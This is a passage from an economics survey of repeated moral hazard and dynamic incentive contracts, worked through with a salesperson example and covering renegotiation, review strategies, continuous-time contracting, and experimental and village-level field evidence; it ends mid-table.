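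Ohlendorf and Schmitz add that an agent can be "overqualified" in a similar way. Suppose an order is worth 2.9 and the firm can choose between two salespeople, whose effort costs them 1 and 0.95. The second is slightly cheaper to motivate, but the firm would be willing to pay for her effort even after a failure, because this would cost 1.425 and bring in 1.45. It therefore can't credibly threaten to stop paying for her effort if she fails, and its profit above the no-effort level is only 0.05. The profit is 0.288 with the first salesperson, because the threat is credible.

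### Should a court enforce the threat?

Schmitz (2005) argues that courts can be right not to enforce clauses that forbid renegotiation, even when both parties knew what they were signing. If an order is worth 4, an enforceable clause would raise the firm's profit by 0.25 and lower the salesperson's rent by 0.5. The total would fall because she wouldn't work after a first-year failure, although her effort would be worth 2 and cost 1.

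In this model, effort is valuable enough that the agent would ideally always work. The firm would prevent this only to reduce her rent. If she had enough wealth, the parties would choose the contract with the largest total gain and divide that gain through an up-front payment, so banning clauses that prevent her from working could not help them.

Schmitz concedes that enforcement can be better in other versions of the model. The project that is too good to be financed shows one reason. If orders are worth 3.1 and starting the business costs 1.7, nobody starts it when the parties can renegotiate. With an enforceable clause, the firm earns 0.31 after paying the start-up cost, and the salesperson earns a rent of 0.5. The argument against enforcement is therefore strongest when the firm would have hired her in any case.

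### When effort can vary

In the example, the firm must be willing to forgo all second-year effort after a failure to carry out its threat. Ohlendorf and Schmitz study a richer model, in which effort can take any value in a range. Both parties are risk-neutral, the agent has no wealth, and each of two periods ends in success or failure. The contract can take any form that respects limited liability, but the parties can renegotiate it.

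They find that second-period effort is higher after a first-period success than after a failure, because second-period incentives reward success and punish failure in the first period. The best contract typically has memory even though the parties can renegotiate.

A small example shows how a contract can still have memory. Suppose the salesperson chooses her probability of success, p, at a cost of p²/2, and an order is worth 0.8. A bonus of b makes her choose p = b. The efficient choice is p = 0.8, but a firm using spot contracts offers a bonus of only 0.4, because raising the bonus means paying more on every order.

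| | Spot contracts | Long-term contract, renegotiation possible | Long-term contract, full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year effort | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Second-year effort after a success | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Second-year effort after a failure | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Firm's expected profit | 0.320 | 0.354 | 0.364 |

After a first-year success, a larger second-year bonus gives her a larger rent. This rent helps motivate her in the first year, so the firm can reduce the first-year bonus by the same amount. The firm's only net expense is then the cost of her effort, so it chooses the efficient level of second-year effort. After a first-year failure, any second-year rent weakens her first-year incentive, so the firm would like to reduce second-year effort below 0.40.

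Renegotiation removes only the second of these distortions. After a failure, both parties would agree to raise effort from 0.28 to 0.40, but after a success effort is already efficient, so no change could benefit both. Here the firm keeps about three quarters of what it would gain from full commitment. It kept none of that gain when she could only work or coast and D was between 3 and 6. The firm keeps more in this case because it can offer extra effort as a reward as well as withhold effort as a punishment.

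#### A decision to invest each year

In an earlier version of the paper, Schmitz and Ohlendorf's *Repeated Moral Hazard, Limited Liability, and Renegotiation*, the principal also decides each period whether to invest, and so can punish a failure by closing the project.

Suppose the salesperson in the last example can work in a given year only if the firm spends 0.17 that year. After a failure, the firm could earn at most 0.16 from a second year before this expense, so it closes the project and has no reason to change its mind. Its expected profit over the two years is 0.056. If an order is worth 0.84 instead of 0.8, the firm could earn 0.176 in the second year before the expense, so it would carry on after a failure. Its expected profit over the two years then falls to 0.052, so the better project is again worth less to the firm, even though effort varies smoothly.

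#### When incentives weaken after success

A different restriction on pay can reverse the pattern. In *Dynamic Bonus Pools* (2011), Budde and Hofmann study an agent with limited liability whose results cannot be verified in court. The principal commits to a fixed total payment, which can go to the agent or to a third party, so it gains nothing by misreporting the results. The best contract has memory, but second-period incentives are weaker after a success and stronger after a failure, because whatever the agent receives for the first period is no longer in the pool for the second. The salesperson's contract has no fixed total, so the firm can offer her more after a good year.

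### One salesperson or two?

A future rent can motivate the salesperson even if the firm never withholds effort, as long as the rent is naturally larger after a success. Schmitz's paper on job design considers two consecutive tasks, where the result of the first changes how much effort matters in the second.

Suppose the first order uses up the most promising customers. After a first-year success, effort raises the chance of a second order by only 1/4, compared with 1/2 after a failure. The firm must then offer a second-year bonus of 4 after a success, which gives the agent a rent of 1. After a failure, the bonus is 2 and the rent is 0.5. If the same agent works in both years, the prospect of the larger rent lowers the first-year bonus from 2 to 1.5, and the total cost is 3. If the firm hires a different agent each year, the first-year bonus stays at 2 because the first agent won't receive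 the second-year rent, and the total cost is 3.375.

The opposite holds when a first order makes later effort more effective, perhaps because a satisfied customer gives a reference. If effort after a first order raises the chance of a second by 5/8, the rent after a success is only 0.4. A salesperson who stays for both years then gains from failing in the first, so she needs a first-year bonus of 2.1. Employing her for both years costs 3, while hiring a different person each year costs 2.925.

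Schmitz contrasts this with earlier work by Bolton and Dewatripont on simultaneous tasks. In their model, the principal should separate conflicting tasks and combine the others. When the tasks come one after the other, the principal should instead combine conflicting tasks and separate the others, because the agent sees the first result before starting the second task. Both conclusions assume that the principal wants effort on every task.

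### Two causes of memory

Risk aversion and limited liability both give the firm a reason to link the two years, but they lead to different contracts.

| | Risk-averse agent who can pay fines | Risk-neutral agent who cannot |
|---|---|---|
| What hidden effort costs the firm | Compensation for risk | A rent |
| Why linking the years saves money | Each reward or punishment is spread over two years | A future rent replaces part of the first-year bonus |
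| Saving if she works in every case | 0.094 | 0 |
| What her right to leave between the years costs the firm | 0.070 | 0 |
| Renegotiation between the years | Harmless | Can remove the saving |

The agent's right to leave costs the firm nothing in the second case because the contract never promises her less than her outside option. The contract's harshest punishment is a second year worth 0 to her, compared with −0.75 for the risk-averse agent.

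For the risk-averse salesperson, the price of second-year effort was 1.4375 + U/2, so it rose with the promised utility U. For the risk-neutral one, it is 1.5 − U until U reaches 0.5, and 1 after that. If the firm owes her nothing, it has to pay her a new rent to make her work. Once it owes her 0.5, it can pay that as a bonus instead, and the only extra expense is the cost of her effort.

Success in the first year can therefore lead the agent to work either less or more in the second. If she is risk-averse, success can make it too expensive for the firm to motivate her, and the firm may reward her with an easier year. The firm instead rewards a risk-neutral agent who has no wealth with a year in which she works harder and earns more. Most salespeople probably dislike risk and have little money to pay fines, so which effect is stronger will depend on the job and their savings.

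## What happens when the relationship lasts for many periods?

Over two years, full commitment recovers at most a quarter of what the firm loses by not seeing effort, because the reward or punishment for the second year's result must all come in that year. A longer relationship lets the firm spread each reward over more years. It also produces a longer record, which is better evidence of effort than one year's result. In most of what follows, the agent is again risk-averse and can pay fines.

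### Judging the agent by her record

The earliest results relied on the long record. *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard* (Rubinstein and Yaari, 1983) studies an insurer and a client who owns an asset. The client can spend money on care, which reduces the expected damage, but the insurer sees only the claims. Each policy covers all damage, so a client who buys insurance only once takes no care.

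The insurer can change this by offering discounts for a good record. At each renewal, it charges a low premium if the client's average past claim is no higher than the expected damage under proper care plus a margin of error. Otherwise it charges a premium so high that she would be better off without insurance.

The margin has to shrink at the right speed. With no margin, a careful client would keep crossing the line through bad luck and would pay the penalty infinitely often. With a fixed margin, she could be slightly careless for ever. Rubinstein and Yaari set the margin after t insured periods at

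√(2λσ² ln ln t / t), with λ > 1

where σ² is the variance of damage under proper care. By a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm, the average claim of a careful client eventually stays within this margin for good. She therefore pays the penalty only a finite number of times, while lasting carelessness always leads to penalties in the end.

A firm could apply the same rule to a salesperson's orders. Hard work achieves a 75 per cent success rate on average. With λ only just above 1, the lowest rate the firm would accept is 67.4 per cent after 100 results and 74.1 per cent after 10,000. A salesperson who coasted one time in ten would average 70 per cent, which is below the minimum after about 260 results.

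Rubinstein and Yaari prove that the insurer can enforce any outcome that leaves both parties at least as well off as they would be without insurance, including outcomes with efficient care. The insurer's rule needs only two premiums and a running average, but the insurer must keep to it, and both parties must care only about their long-run average payoffs. A thousand bad years don't change a long-run average, so the result doesn't show how well the rule works for people who discount the future.

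Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, allows for discounting. He constructs what he calls review strategies:

1. For R periods, the principal pays the agent a flat wage whatever the results.
2. The principal then counts the successes. The agent passes if they fall short of the number expected from efficient effort by no more than a margin B.
3. If she passes, a new review begins. If she fails, the two go back to the ordinary one-period contract for M periods before the next review.

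Suppose a review covers 100 results and the quota is 65, which is 10 below the average for a hard-working salesperson. If she works hard throughout, she fails only about 1 per cent of reviews, through bad luck. However, each period of coasting lowers her expected total by half an order, so 20 such periods would bring it down to the quota.

A longer review reduces both problems. Radner lets the margin, B, grow in proportion to a power of R between 1/2 and 1. Variation due to luck grows only with the square root of R, so the margin eventually covers almost all of it. B also grows more slowly than R, so the room for coasting becomes a smaller share of the review. If the power is 0.6, a review of 10,000 results has a margin of about 158, and coasting in only 3 per cent of the periods would use it up.

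A longer review also delays the punishment, so it works only if the agent is patient enough. Radner proves that review strategies can bring both parties as close to the efficient outcome as desired if their discount factors are close enough to 1.

These strategies need no contract lasting more than one period. The principal might be tempted to stop paying the flat wage once the agent has met her quota and can ease off. If the principal stops, the agent acts only in her own immediate interest for a set number of periods, and this threat is enough to keep the principal paying.

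Radner does not think review strategies are the best the parties could do. An agent who has met her quota, or can no longer reach it, has no reason to work until the next review. He suggests giving her a share of any revenue above the quota and making the penalty longer when she misses it by more, but does not know whether these changes would be enough. *Optimal Principal Agent Contracts for a Class of Incentive Schemes* (1990) studies a related rule without separate reviews. The agent earns a constant wage and keeps her job as long as her cumulative shortfall from a required rate of profit stays below a maximum.

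Patience does not make every repeated relationship efficient. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes a partnership that stays a fixed distance from efficiency however little the partners discount the future, as long as they discount it at all. When a partnership does badly, the partners may be unable to tell who slacked, so punishment has to hurt everyone. By contrast, when the salesperson fails, most of what she loses goes to the firm. Bhaskar and Mailath found that a longer relationship makes effort more expensive if the parties are still learning how hard a job is and can sign only spot contracts.

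### One promise at a time

Review strategies come close to efficiency when the parties are very patient, but they are not the cheapest way to motivate an agent at a given discount factor. Spear and Srivastava found a way to solve for the best contract. In their method, the promised utility U still summarises the past, but it is now the agent's discounted utility from all future years.

With no last year, the firm faces the same problem every January. Owing the salesperson U, it chooses her utility from this year's pay after success and failure, u_S and u_F, and the promises with which she will start the next year, U_S and U_F. Let K(U) be the lowest expected cost, discounted to the present, of keeping the promise U while getting effort every year. Then

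K(U) = the minimum of π1[h(u_S) + δK(U_S)] + (1−π1)[h(u_F) + δK(U_F)]

subject to the incentive constraint and the promise-keeping constraint:

(u_S + δU_S) − (u_F + δU_F) ≥ ψ/Δπ

π1(u_S + δU_S) + (1−π1)(u_F + δU_F) − ψ ≥ U

The firm's expected profit is its expected revenue minus K(U), so minimising the cost maximises profit. K appears on both sides because next year's problem has the same form as this year's. The solution is a function K that, when put into the right-hand side, produces the same K on the left. The contract is then a simple rule that turns the current promise and the latest result into pay and a new promise.

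Georgiadis, in *Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems*, derives the properties of this contract from first-order conditions. They also follow from small changes to the contract.

Rogerson's two-year argument still applies, so after either success or failure, an extra unit of utility must cost the principal the same now as later: h′(u_S) = K′(U_S) and h′(u_F) = K′(U_F).

Now suppose the firm owes her slightly more, U + ε. It can deliver the extra utility by raising both U_S and U_F by ε/δ, which leaves her incentive to work unchanged. After discounting, this costs ε times the average of K′ over the two new promises. At the best contract, no other way of delivering a small extra amount is cheaper, so

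K′(U) = π1K′(U_S) + (1−π1)K′(U_F)

The marginal cost of the promise and its marginal value to the firm, −K′(U), are both martingales, meaning that the expected value of each next year equals its value this year.

### The running example over a long career

With the quadratic cost h(u) = u + ru²/2, the equation for K has an exact solution as long as h is increasing. Suppose that K is also quadratic:

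K(U) = a + bU + gU²/2

Its slope, b + gU, is linear in U, so the martingale condition makes the expected new promise equal to the old one. The promise-keeping constraint then sets her average utility from this year's pay at ψ + (1−δ)U, the disutility of effort plus one year's share of the promise.

The marginal cost of that average, 1 + r[ψ + (1−δ)U], must equal b + gU for every promise. So b = 1 + rψ and g = r(1−δ). (In the running example b is also 1 + r, but only because ψ is 1.)

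Setting h′ equal to K′ after each result gives u_S = ψ + (1−δ)U_S and u_F = ψ + (1−δ)U_F. The gap in this year's utility is therefore 1−δ times the gap between the new promises. Adding the discounted gap in promises makes the total gap exactly U_S − U_F, which the incentive constraint sets at ψ/Δπ. Hence

U_S = U + (1−π1)ψ/Δπ

U_F = U − π1ψ/Δπ

In the running example, the promise rises by 0.5 after a success and falls by 1.5 after a failure, whatever the discount factor δ. For δ = 0.9, the table compares a spot contract with the first year of the long contract, which starts from a promise of 0.

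| | Spot contract | Long contract, first year |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from pay after success | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Utility from pay after failure | −0.5 | 0.85 |
| Pay after success | 2.0625 | 1.326 |
| Pay after failure | −0.4375 | 1.031 |
| Next promise after success | 0 | 0.5 |
| Next promise after failure | 0 | −1.5 |
| Firm's cost per year, over the whole relationship | 1.4375 | 1.26875 |
| Loss per year from hidden effort | 0.1875 | 0.01875 |

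Each success gives the salesperson a permanent raise worth 0.05 units of utility a year, starting in the current year, and each failure brings a permanent cut worth 0.15. Because these changes last forever, a gap of 0.2 between success and failure in any one year is enough to make her work, compared with 2 under a spot contract. After ten failures in a row, her pay would be −0.4375, the same as after a single failure under a spot contract.

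Her promise depends only on how many successes and failures she has had, not on their order. After n years, it is approximately normally distributed with a variance of 0.75n.

Under spot contracts, hidden effort costs the firm 0.1875 each year. With commitment, it costs the firm 0.1875 in total, discounted over the whole relationship, whatever the value of δ. The average loss per year is therefore 1−δ times the spot loss, so commitment recovers a share δ of that loss, which is 90 per cent here. As δ approaches 1, the firm earns almost as much per year as if it could see effort.

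A contract with a fixed end also improves with length. Suppose neither party discounts. With n years left, including the current one, the firm can spread each year's reward or punishment over n years, and the cost of risk falls from 0.1875 to 0.1875/n. Over T years, the total loss is

0.1875 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)

This is 0.281 for two years and 0.344 for three. For ten years, it would be about 0.55, or 0.055 a year. The quadratic formula is only approximate for contracts longer than three years, because a run of failures would take utility below −2.

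The infinite contract reaches the same limit, but much later. Utility from pay falls to −2 when the promise falls to −30. This would take 20 failures in a row at the start, or 25 failures in the first 40 years, whereas a hard-working salesperson expects ten in that time. But the promise does not tend to return to 0, so over an endless career it will certainly reach −30. The quadratic solution is therefore a good guide to the first few decades but cannot describe the very long run.

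It also assumes that the firm always wants effort. When the firm has promised her U, a year of effort costs it 1.494 + 0.05U more than a year off. If an order is worth 4, effort is worth 2 to the firm, so after 21 successes in a row the firm would gain by giving her a year off.

### Why binding contracts can lead to poverty

Green (1987) and Thomas and Worrall (1990) studied the very long run in models where the agent hides her income instead of her effort, as in Phelan's insurance market. The best contract gives her money after she reports a low income but, to keep her honest, promises her less in future.

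As Phelan explains, agents in Green's model have exponential utility. Consumption is the sum of a temporary part and a random walk that drifts downwards, so almost everyone eventually becomes extremely poor. Thomas and Worrall found the same outcome for one borrower and one lender with a wider range of utility functions.

The argument uses the martingale property. The marginal cost of a promise is always positive, and a positive martingale must converge. Its limit cannot be positive, because the contract has to keep changing the promise to make honest reports worthwhile, so the marginal cost must approach zero. That happens only when the agent is extremely poor, so her consumption falls without limit.

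A simple gamble shows how nearly everyone can lose while the average stays the same. Suppose a stake of 1 is equally likely to rise or fall by half each period, so its expected value is always 1. After 50 rises and 50 falls, in any order, the stake is worth less than one millionth, but a few extremely lucky players win enough to keep the average at 1.

In *Credit Market Conditions for Mass Enrichment or Impoverishment*, Myerson (2025) revisits this result with an example. An agent's income each period is 0 or 2 with equal probability, her discount factor is 0.9, and her utility from consuming x is −e^(−x/2). Without credit or insurance, her risky income is worth the same to her as a certain 0.76 a period. With perfect insurance, she could consume 1 each period.

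In the example, the best plan with a single banker, to whom she is bound forever, is worth almost as much to her as a guaranteed 0.99. Her wealth falls by 0.67 after a low income and rises by 0.65 after a high one. On average it falls by only 0.011 a period, so this drift takes several thousand periods to outweigh ordinary luck. The poverty result holds with probability one, but in this example it takes much longer than a human lifetime to matter.

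The long-run result reverses if the agent always has access to a competitive credit market. Marginal utility itself then becomes a martingale and approaches zero, so her wealth grows without limit. In the same example, an agent who saves and borrows at the market rate gains 0.025 a period on average. But at the start, her plan is worth the same to her as a guaranteed 0.975, less than the 0.99 she could get by committing to one banker. Myerson proves that agents generally face this choice, and that the results also hold when they hide their effort.

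He therefore suggests that a society may have to stop its citizens from signing away their access to credit if it wants them to prosper. He compares this with Solon's law in ancient Athens, which forbade citizens to offer themselves as collateral for loans.

Phelan had written that secret borrowing and lending would not affect the long-run result. This is true in that fortunes still spread apart without limit, but Myerson showed that the direction changes.

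The result depends on binding agents forever. Phelan notes that at least half of the population in these models would eventually pay any amount to escape their contracts. If agents can leave for another firm, competition limits how little they can be promised, and consumption has a stable long-run distribution. Myerson points out that even without a right to leave, people who are poor enough might flee or rebel.

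### Careers with an end

The salesperson's utility from pay cannot fall below −2, so she cannot keep getting poorer forever. As the utility she is promised approaches its lowest possible level, the firm has less to take away from her and eventually cannot make her work. Sannikov studies what happens then in a continuous-time model where the agent can choose any effort in a range.

Output X grows at a rate equal to the agent's effort a, plus noise with standard deviation σ. If W is the utility she expects from the rest of the contract, measured as a yearly average, and ρ is the discount rate, then

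dW = ρ[W − u(c) + k(a)]dt + ρY(dX − a dt)

Here c is her current pay and k(a) is her disutility from effort a. The first part describes what happens if output is as expected. The promise grows with interest and shrinks as she receives utility. The second part raises or lowers the promise when output is better or worse than expected, and Y determines by how much. She chooses the effort at which her marginal disutility equals Y, so the firm sets Y = k′(a) to get effort a.

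If F(W) is the firm's profit, the best effort maximises

a + F′(W)k(a) + ½ρσ²k′(a)²F″(W)

The first term is output, the second is the cost of compensating her for effort, and the third is the cost of making her bear risk. Compensating her for effort costs more as the promise W rises. The cost of risk often falls, because the relationship is more likely to end when W is low. Effort can therefore rise and fall several times as W grows.

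The contract starts with W between two retirement points. At the upper one, which exists only under the conditions mentioned earlier, the firm retires her on constant pay. At the lower one, W is 0 and she receives nothing from then on. If the firm planned to pay her again, she could guarantee herself more than 0 by not working, so the firm can hold her to 0 only by ending her pay.

Sannikov calls the range just above the lower point probationary. The worker gets no current pay there, which lets the promise grow away from 0 as quickly as possible. The inverse Euler equation fails in this range because the firm would like to pay her less than nothing.

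Sannikov computes an example in which utility is the square root of consumption, the cost of effort is 0.5a² + 0.4a, the discount rate is 0.1 and σ is 1. The agent's promised future utility tends to rise throughout its range, so even an agent who starts near the bottom is more likely to retire at the top than at the bottom. In a simulated population of identical agents, income inequality generally grows over time while average effort falls.

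#### Quitting, replacement and promotion

If the agent can leave for an outside job, she quits at a point above 0 instead of retiring with nothing. If the firm can replace her, it hires someone else when she retires. It may also be able to promote her, which means paying for training that makes her more productive but also improves her outside options. Sannikov compares each case with the original contract at the same positive wage:

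| | Timing of pay | Effort | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can quit | Later | Lower | More immediate |
| Firm can replace her | Earlier or later | Higher | More distant |
| Firm can promote her | Later | Higher | More distant |

When the agent can quit, the firm delays her pay so that the value of what it has promised her stays well above the level at which she would leave. It also relies more on current pay for incentives, because it cannot threaten her with as bad a future. Promotion gives the firm a cheaper way to reward her later. The firm delays promotion because the training is expensive and a trained agent is harder to keep. If other employers value the training more, promotion becomes a less useful reward and she works less hard beforehand.

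#### What patience hides

Sannikov confirms that the loss from hidden effort disappears as the parties become more patient. For a small discount rate ρ, the loss per unit of time is approximately

½ρα²σ²A

where α is the amount of money per unit of output that makes her willing to work, and A is her absolute risk aversion. The loss is proportional to the discount rate, just as the loss in the quadratic example is proportional to 1−δ.

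However, he thinks the patient case is of limited interest. When ρ is close to zero, the value promised to the agent stops drifting, her effort stays roughly constant, and her pay is neither brought forward nor delayed. Efficiency is easy to prove here partly because retirement, quitting and running out of punishments barely matter. Employers who discount the future noticeably still have to deal with all three.

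### A floor on pay and a deadline

*A Continuous-Time Dynamic Contracting Problem with Limited Liability and Finite Horizon* (Bovo, De Angelis and Villeneuve, 2026) adds a deadline and a floor on pay to a model by Holmstrom and Milgrom. The agent has exponential utility, and the principal pays her once, at the end. Without the floor, that payment would be a linear function of output, and the agent could lose any amount.

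The final payment cannot be negative, so the contract's value to the agent cannot fall below zero at any earlier date. If bad results bring that value to zero, it stays there and she stops working. This happens before the deadline with positive probability, even though both sides would have gained from more effort.

To reduce this danger, the principal initially makes the contract less sensitive to results. As the deadline approaches, there is less time for bad luck to end the agent's effort, so the principal can make incentives stronger. Just before the deadline, any agent whose contract still has positive value faces incentives as strong as they would be without the floor. Earlier, incentives are stronger for agents who have done well, because the value of their contracts is further from zero.

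Incentives also become stronger over time in the salesperson's fixed-length contract, but there it is because the reward for a success is spread over fewer years as the end approaches. When n years are left, the gap in her yearly utility between success and failure is 2/n. The total reward for a success, including later years, stays the same, whereas in Bovo and colleagues' model it grows.

The principal also gives the agent more than her outside option when she signs, which the paper calls a "Golden Hello". This extra amount keeps her value further from zero, and the principal offers more of it when the contract is longer. Bargaining power alone would not explain why the amount depends on the contract's length.

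Bovo and colleagues show that incentives can strengthen near the end of a career without either of the causes economists have usually given, which are the loss of reputation as a motive and managers' attempts to manipulate short-term results. Their explanation predicts the largest increase for agents close to the floor, which could help distinguish it from the others.

### When commitment brings incentives forward

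In most of these contracts, part of the reward for current work comes later. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, finds the opposite pattern when the parties disagree about how to work rather than whether to work. An investor funds an entrepreneur seeking a single breakthrough. The entrepreneur can keep trying her existing approaches or pay to develop a new one, but she doesn't know which of them can succeed.

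The investor and the entrepreneur both want a breakthrough as soon as possible, and the entrepreneur is willing to work. But she receives only a share of the breakthrough's value, so she develops too few new approaches and spends too long on each. A larger share would encourage her to search more widely but leave less for the investor.

If both know how difficult the problem is, the investor commits to a share that shrinks over time. A new approach tried early may succeed at once, and if it doesn't, it remains available and increases the chance of success later. Early exploration is therefore worth more to the investor, who pays more for it. The salesperson's work in one year has no effect on the next, so this reason for strong early incentives doesn't apply to her. The breakthrough also ends the project, so there are no later periods over which to spread risk, as her contract does.

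If neither the investor nor the entrepreneur knows how difficult the problem is, each failure makes both more pessimistic. The investor may therefore have to offer a larger share later to keep the entrepreneur exploring. Wu shows that the share can both rise and fall over time, and that the best contract sometimes tolerates or even rewards early failure.

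## Do experiments and field data bear the theory out?

Laboratory experimenters can ensure that only the contract links the two periods. Field researchers seldom see effort, and they often have to infer the contract's terms from how pay or spending depends on past results.

### Two periods in a laboratory

Nieken and Schmitz's experiment, *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory*, tests whether a future rent motivates an agent whom the firm cannot fine, but it does not test Rogerson's explanation of why contracts have memory.

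The experiment put 358 students at the University of Cologne into pairs of one principal and one agent. Each pair went through the two periods once, so nobody could build a reputation or learn from earlier rounds. In each period, effort cost the agent 20 taler (the experiment's currency) and guaranteed success, while without effort the chance of success was one half. A success was worth 70 taler to the principal.

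The principal chose from eight contracts. Four had no memory and paid 25, 30, 35 or 40 for each success. The other four paid 50, 60, 70 or 80 for two successes and nothing otherwise.

Without memory, a self-interested, risk-neutral agent must be paid at least 40 per success to work, because effort costs 20 and raises the chance of being paid by 50 percentage points. The principal then earns 140 − 80 = 60. With memory, the principal can pay 60 only if both periods succeed, and this is enough to make the agent work in both. An agent who does so gets 60 − 40 = 20. An agent who shirks in the first period still has a 50% chance of success, after which he can work in the second and get 60 − 20 = 40, so his expected payoff is also 20. The principal now earns 140 − 60 = 80.

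| Contract | Principals who chose it | Predicted profit | Actual average profit | Agents who worked in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per success | 15 | 45 | 51.0 | 7% |
| 30 per success | 12 | 40 | 56.7 | 17% |
| 35 per success | 16 | 35 | 37.2 | 19% |
| 40 per success | 13 | 60 | 46.2 | 46% |
| 50 for two successes | 36 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 28% |
| 60 for two successes | 22 | 80 | 71.8 | 73% |
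| 70 for two successes | 40 | 70 | 68.3 | 95% |
| 80 for two successes | 25 | 60 | 56.4 | 84% |

Sixty-nine per cent of the principals chose a contract with memory. Each of these contracts earned more on average than the one that paid half as much per success, although the difference in earnings between the contracts that paid 50 and 25 was not statistically significant.

Agents also responded to memory as predicted. Under the contracts with memory, 79 per cent of agents worked in the second period after a first-period success, but only 8 per cent did so after a failure, when they had nothing left to gain. Under the contracts without memory, the figures were 27 and 17 per cent, and the first-period result had no significant effect.

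The principals departed from the theory more than the agents did. The most profitable contract paid 60, but only 12 per cent of principals chose it. The most common choice was 70, which splits the revenue equally if both periods succeed, and many principals explained that half was a fair offer. At 60 the agent is indifferent between working and coasting, and over a quarter of agents coasted in the first period. At 70 almost all agents worked, and the average profit was only 3.6 lower than at 60. Some principals may therefore have chosen 70 partly to reduce the risk of coasting, as well as to be fair.

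Fairness cannot explain every choice, since about 15 per cent of principals offered 25 or 30 per success, which is too little to make the agent work. Nieken and Schmitz therefore fitted a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. Measured by likelihood, its fit is 45 per cent of the way from random choice to the best possible fit. Adding a dislike of unequal earnings raises this to about two thirds, though only the dislike of earning more than the other player mattered.

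Because effort guaranteed success, a failure proved that the agent had shirked. An agent who worked hard could not lose her pay through bad luck, so we can learn little from the experiment about the cost of risk. The principals also chose from a short list, so they did not have to think of a contract with memory themselves. The 754 participants in Hoppe and Schmitz's *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility* (2018) negotiated their own contracts, but for only one period.

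Other experiments cast doubt on the assumption that a contract leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2024) reports eight experiments in which employers and workers could also benefit from cooperating voluntarily. Incentive contracts could reduce this cooperation even after the incentives had ended. If salespeople react the same way, strong first-year incentives can reduce their voluntary cooperation in the second year, an effect the two-year model leaves out.

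### Testing the inverse Euler equation in Indian villages

The sharpest test of Rogerson's theory uses consumption data. Much of the evidence comes from poor villages, where households help each other through gifts and flexible loans. The village as a whole acts as the principal and insures each household against bad luck.

If hidden effort is the only obstacle to insurance, consumption follows the inverse Euler equation, which keeps 1/u′ constant on average. If households instead rely on their own saving and borrowing, consumption follows the ordinary Euler equation, which keeps u′ constant on average. Both equations hold under full insurance.

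Suppose a household with logarithmic utility consumes 100 this year and has an even chance of consuming 120 next year. Under the inverse Euler equation, it must consume 80 in the bad case, so that the average stays at 100. Under the ordinary Euler equation, it must consume 85.7, which raises the average to 102.9. Consumption tends to grow in this second case because the household saves as a precaution.

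Ligon (1998), in *Risk Sharing and Information in Village Economies*, tested whether consumption in three South Indian villages followed the inverse Euler equation or the ordinary one. The evidence for the inverse equation was quite strong in two villages. In the third, some households fitted the inverse equation and others the ordinary one.

This test is weak, as Li and Ligon (2020) explain, because it assumes that the interest rate equals the rate at which households discount the future. If interest exceeded impatience by 2.9 per cent in the example, the inverse Euler equation would also predict average consumption of 102.9, so the two explanations would predict the same spending. A researcher who does not know what interest villagers pay and receive can therefore mistake one explanation for the other.

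### Hidden effort or hidden income in Thailand?

*Distinguishing barriers to insurance in Thai villages* (Kinnan, 2011) used a test that does not depend on the interest rate. It followed 531 households in 16 villages from 1999 to 2005. The households were well but not fully insured. When a household's income rose by 10 per cent, its consumption rose by about 0.8 per cent, or by 2.1 per cent when Kinnan used rainfall to correct for errors in measured income.

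Kinnan asked whether last year's income helps to predict this year's consumption once last year's consumption and the village's overall fortunes are known. The rival explanations give different answers:

| What limits insurance | Effect of higher income last year on consumption now, given consumption last year |
|---|---|
| Households can only save and borrow | None |
| Households can save but not borrow | Negative |
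| Households are free to leave | None |
| The village cannot see effort | None |
| The village cannot see income | Positive |

A household that secretly saves and borrows at the market rate follows the ordinary Euler equation, so this case belongs in the first row. Kinnan shows that the inverse Euler equation still holds under hidden effort even if past effort affects present results.

When households can hide income, Rogerson's small change to the contract no longer leaves incentives unchanged. Suppose a low-income household consumes 50 after receiving help. A household that falsely reported the same income while hiding another 50 would consume 100. With logarithmic utility, one more unit of money today is worth twice as much to the honest household as to the liar. The village can therefore deter lying by giving more help now and promising less later. Households that report a low income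 then consume less the following year than one would predict from their current consumption.

Kinnan found that, holding last year's consumption fixed, 10 per cent higher income last year went with about 0.4 per cent higher consumption this year, and the result was highly significant. This counts against saving, freedom to leave and hidden effort as complete explanations, though any of them could still operate alongside hidden income.

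Survey errors could produce the same pattern. If households misreport last year's consumption, last year's income carries extra information about what they really consumed. When Kinnan corrected for this using consumption from two years earlier, the effect fell from 0.045 to 0.021 but was still about four times its standard error. Habit could also play a part, since people who adjust slowly to a higher income would still be raising their spending a year later.

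Her further checks are less convincing. The effect should be weaker for households whose income the village can predict from rainfall, but it was 0.047 for those households and 0.056 for the others, a difference well within the margin of error.

Kinnan also compared crop and livestock income. The effect of last year's crop income on this year's consumption was 1.6 times its effect on last year's consumption, while for livestock income the ratio was 0.6. The two ratios would be equal if last year's consumption captured everything relevant, and she rejected equality at the 5 per cent level. She takes the difference as support for hidden income, because crops are easier to observe than animals. But livestock income, which is easier to hide, should then have the larger delayed effect, so the difference seems to go the wrong way.

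She ran a separate test of freedom to leave. A household about to leave gets just enough to make it stay. That amount depends on its current income and not on old promises, so its past consumption should not help predict its present consumption. The households most likely to have received such an increase are the quarter whose consumption grew fastest, but among them past consumption still predicted present consumption almost one for one. Part of this may come from sorting households by consumption growth, which makes past and present consumption move together if the survey measures income badly.

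The published version, *Distinguishing Barriers to Insurance in Thai Villages* (Kinnan, 2022), adds a test that allows for more kinds of measurement error and for differences between households. It again rejects freedom to leave and hidden effort as the barrier to insurance, and supports hidden income.

### When several models fit the same households

Karaivanov and Townsend (2013), in *Dynamic Financial Constraints*, also studied Thai households, in this case ones that ran farms or small businesses. They solved six complete models and asked which made the observed data most likely. Depending on the model, households had no financial links, could only save, could save and borrow, could hide their effort, were free to leave their contract, or had full insurance.

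The answer depended on where the households lived and which data went into the comparison:

| Data used | Best fit in rural areas | Best fit in urban areas |
|---|---|---|
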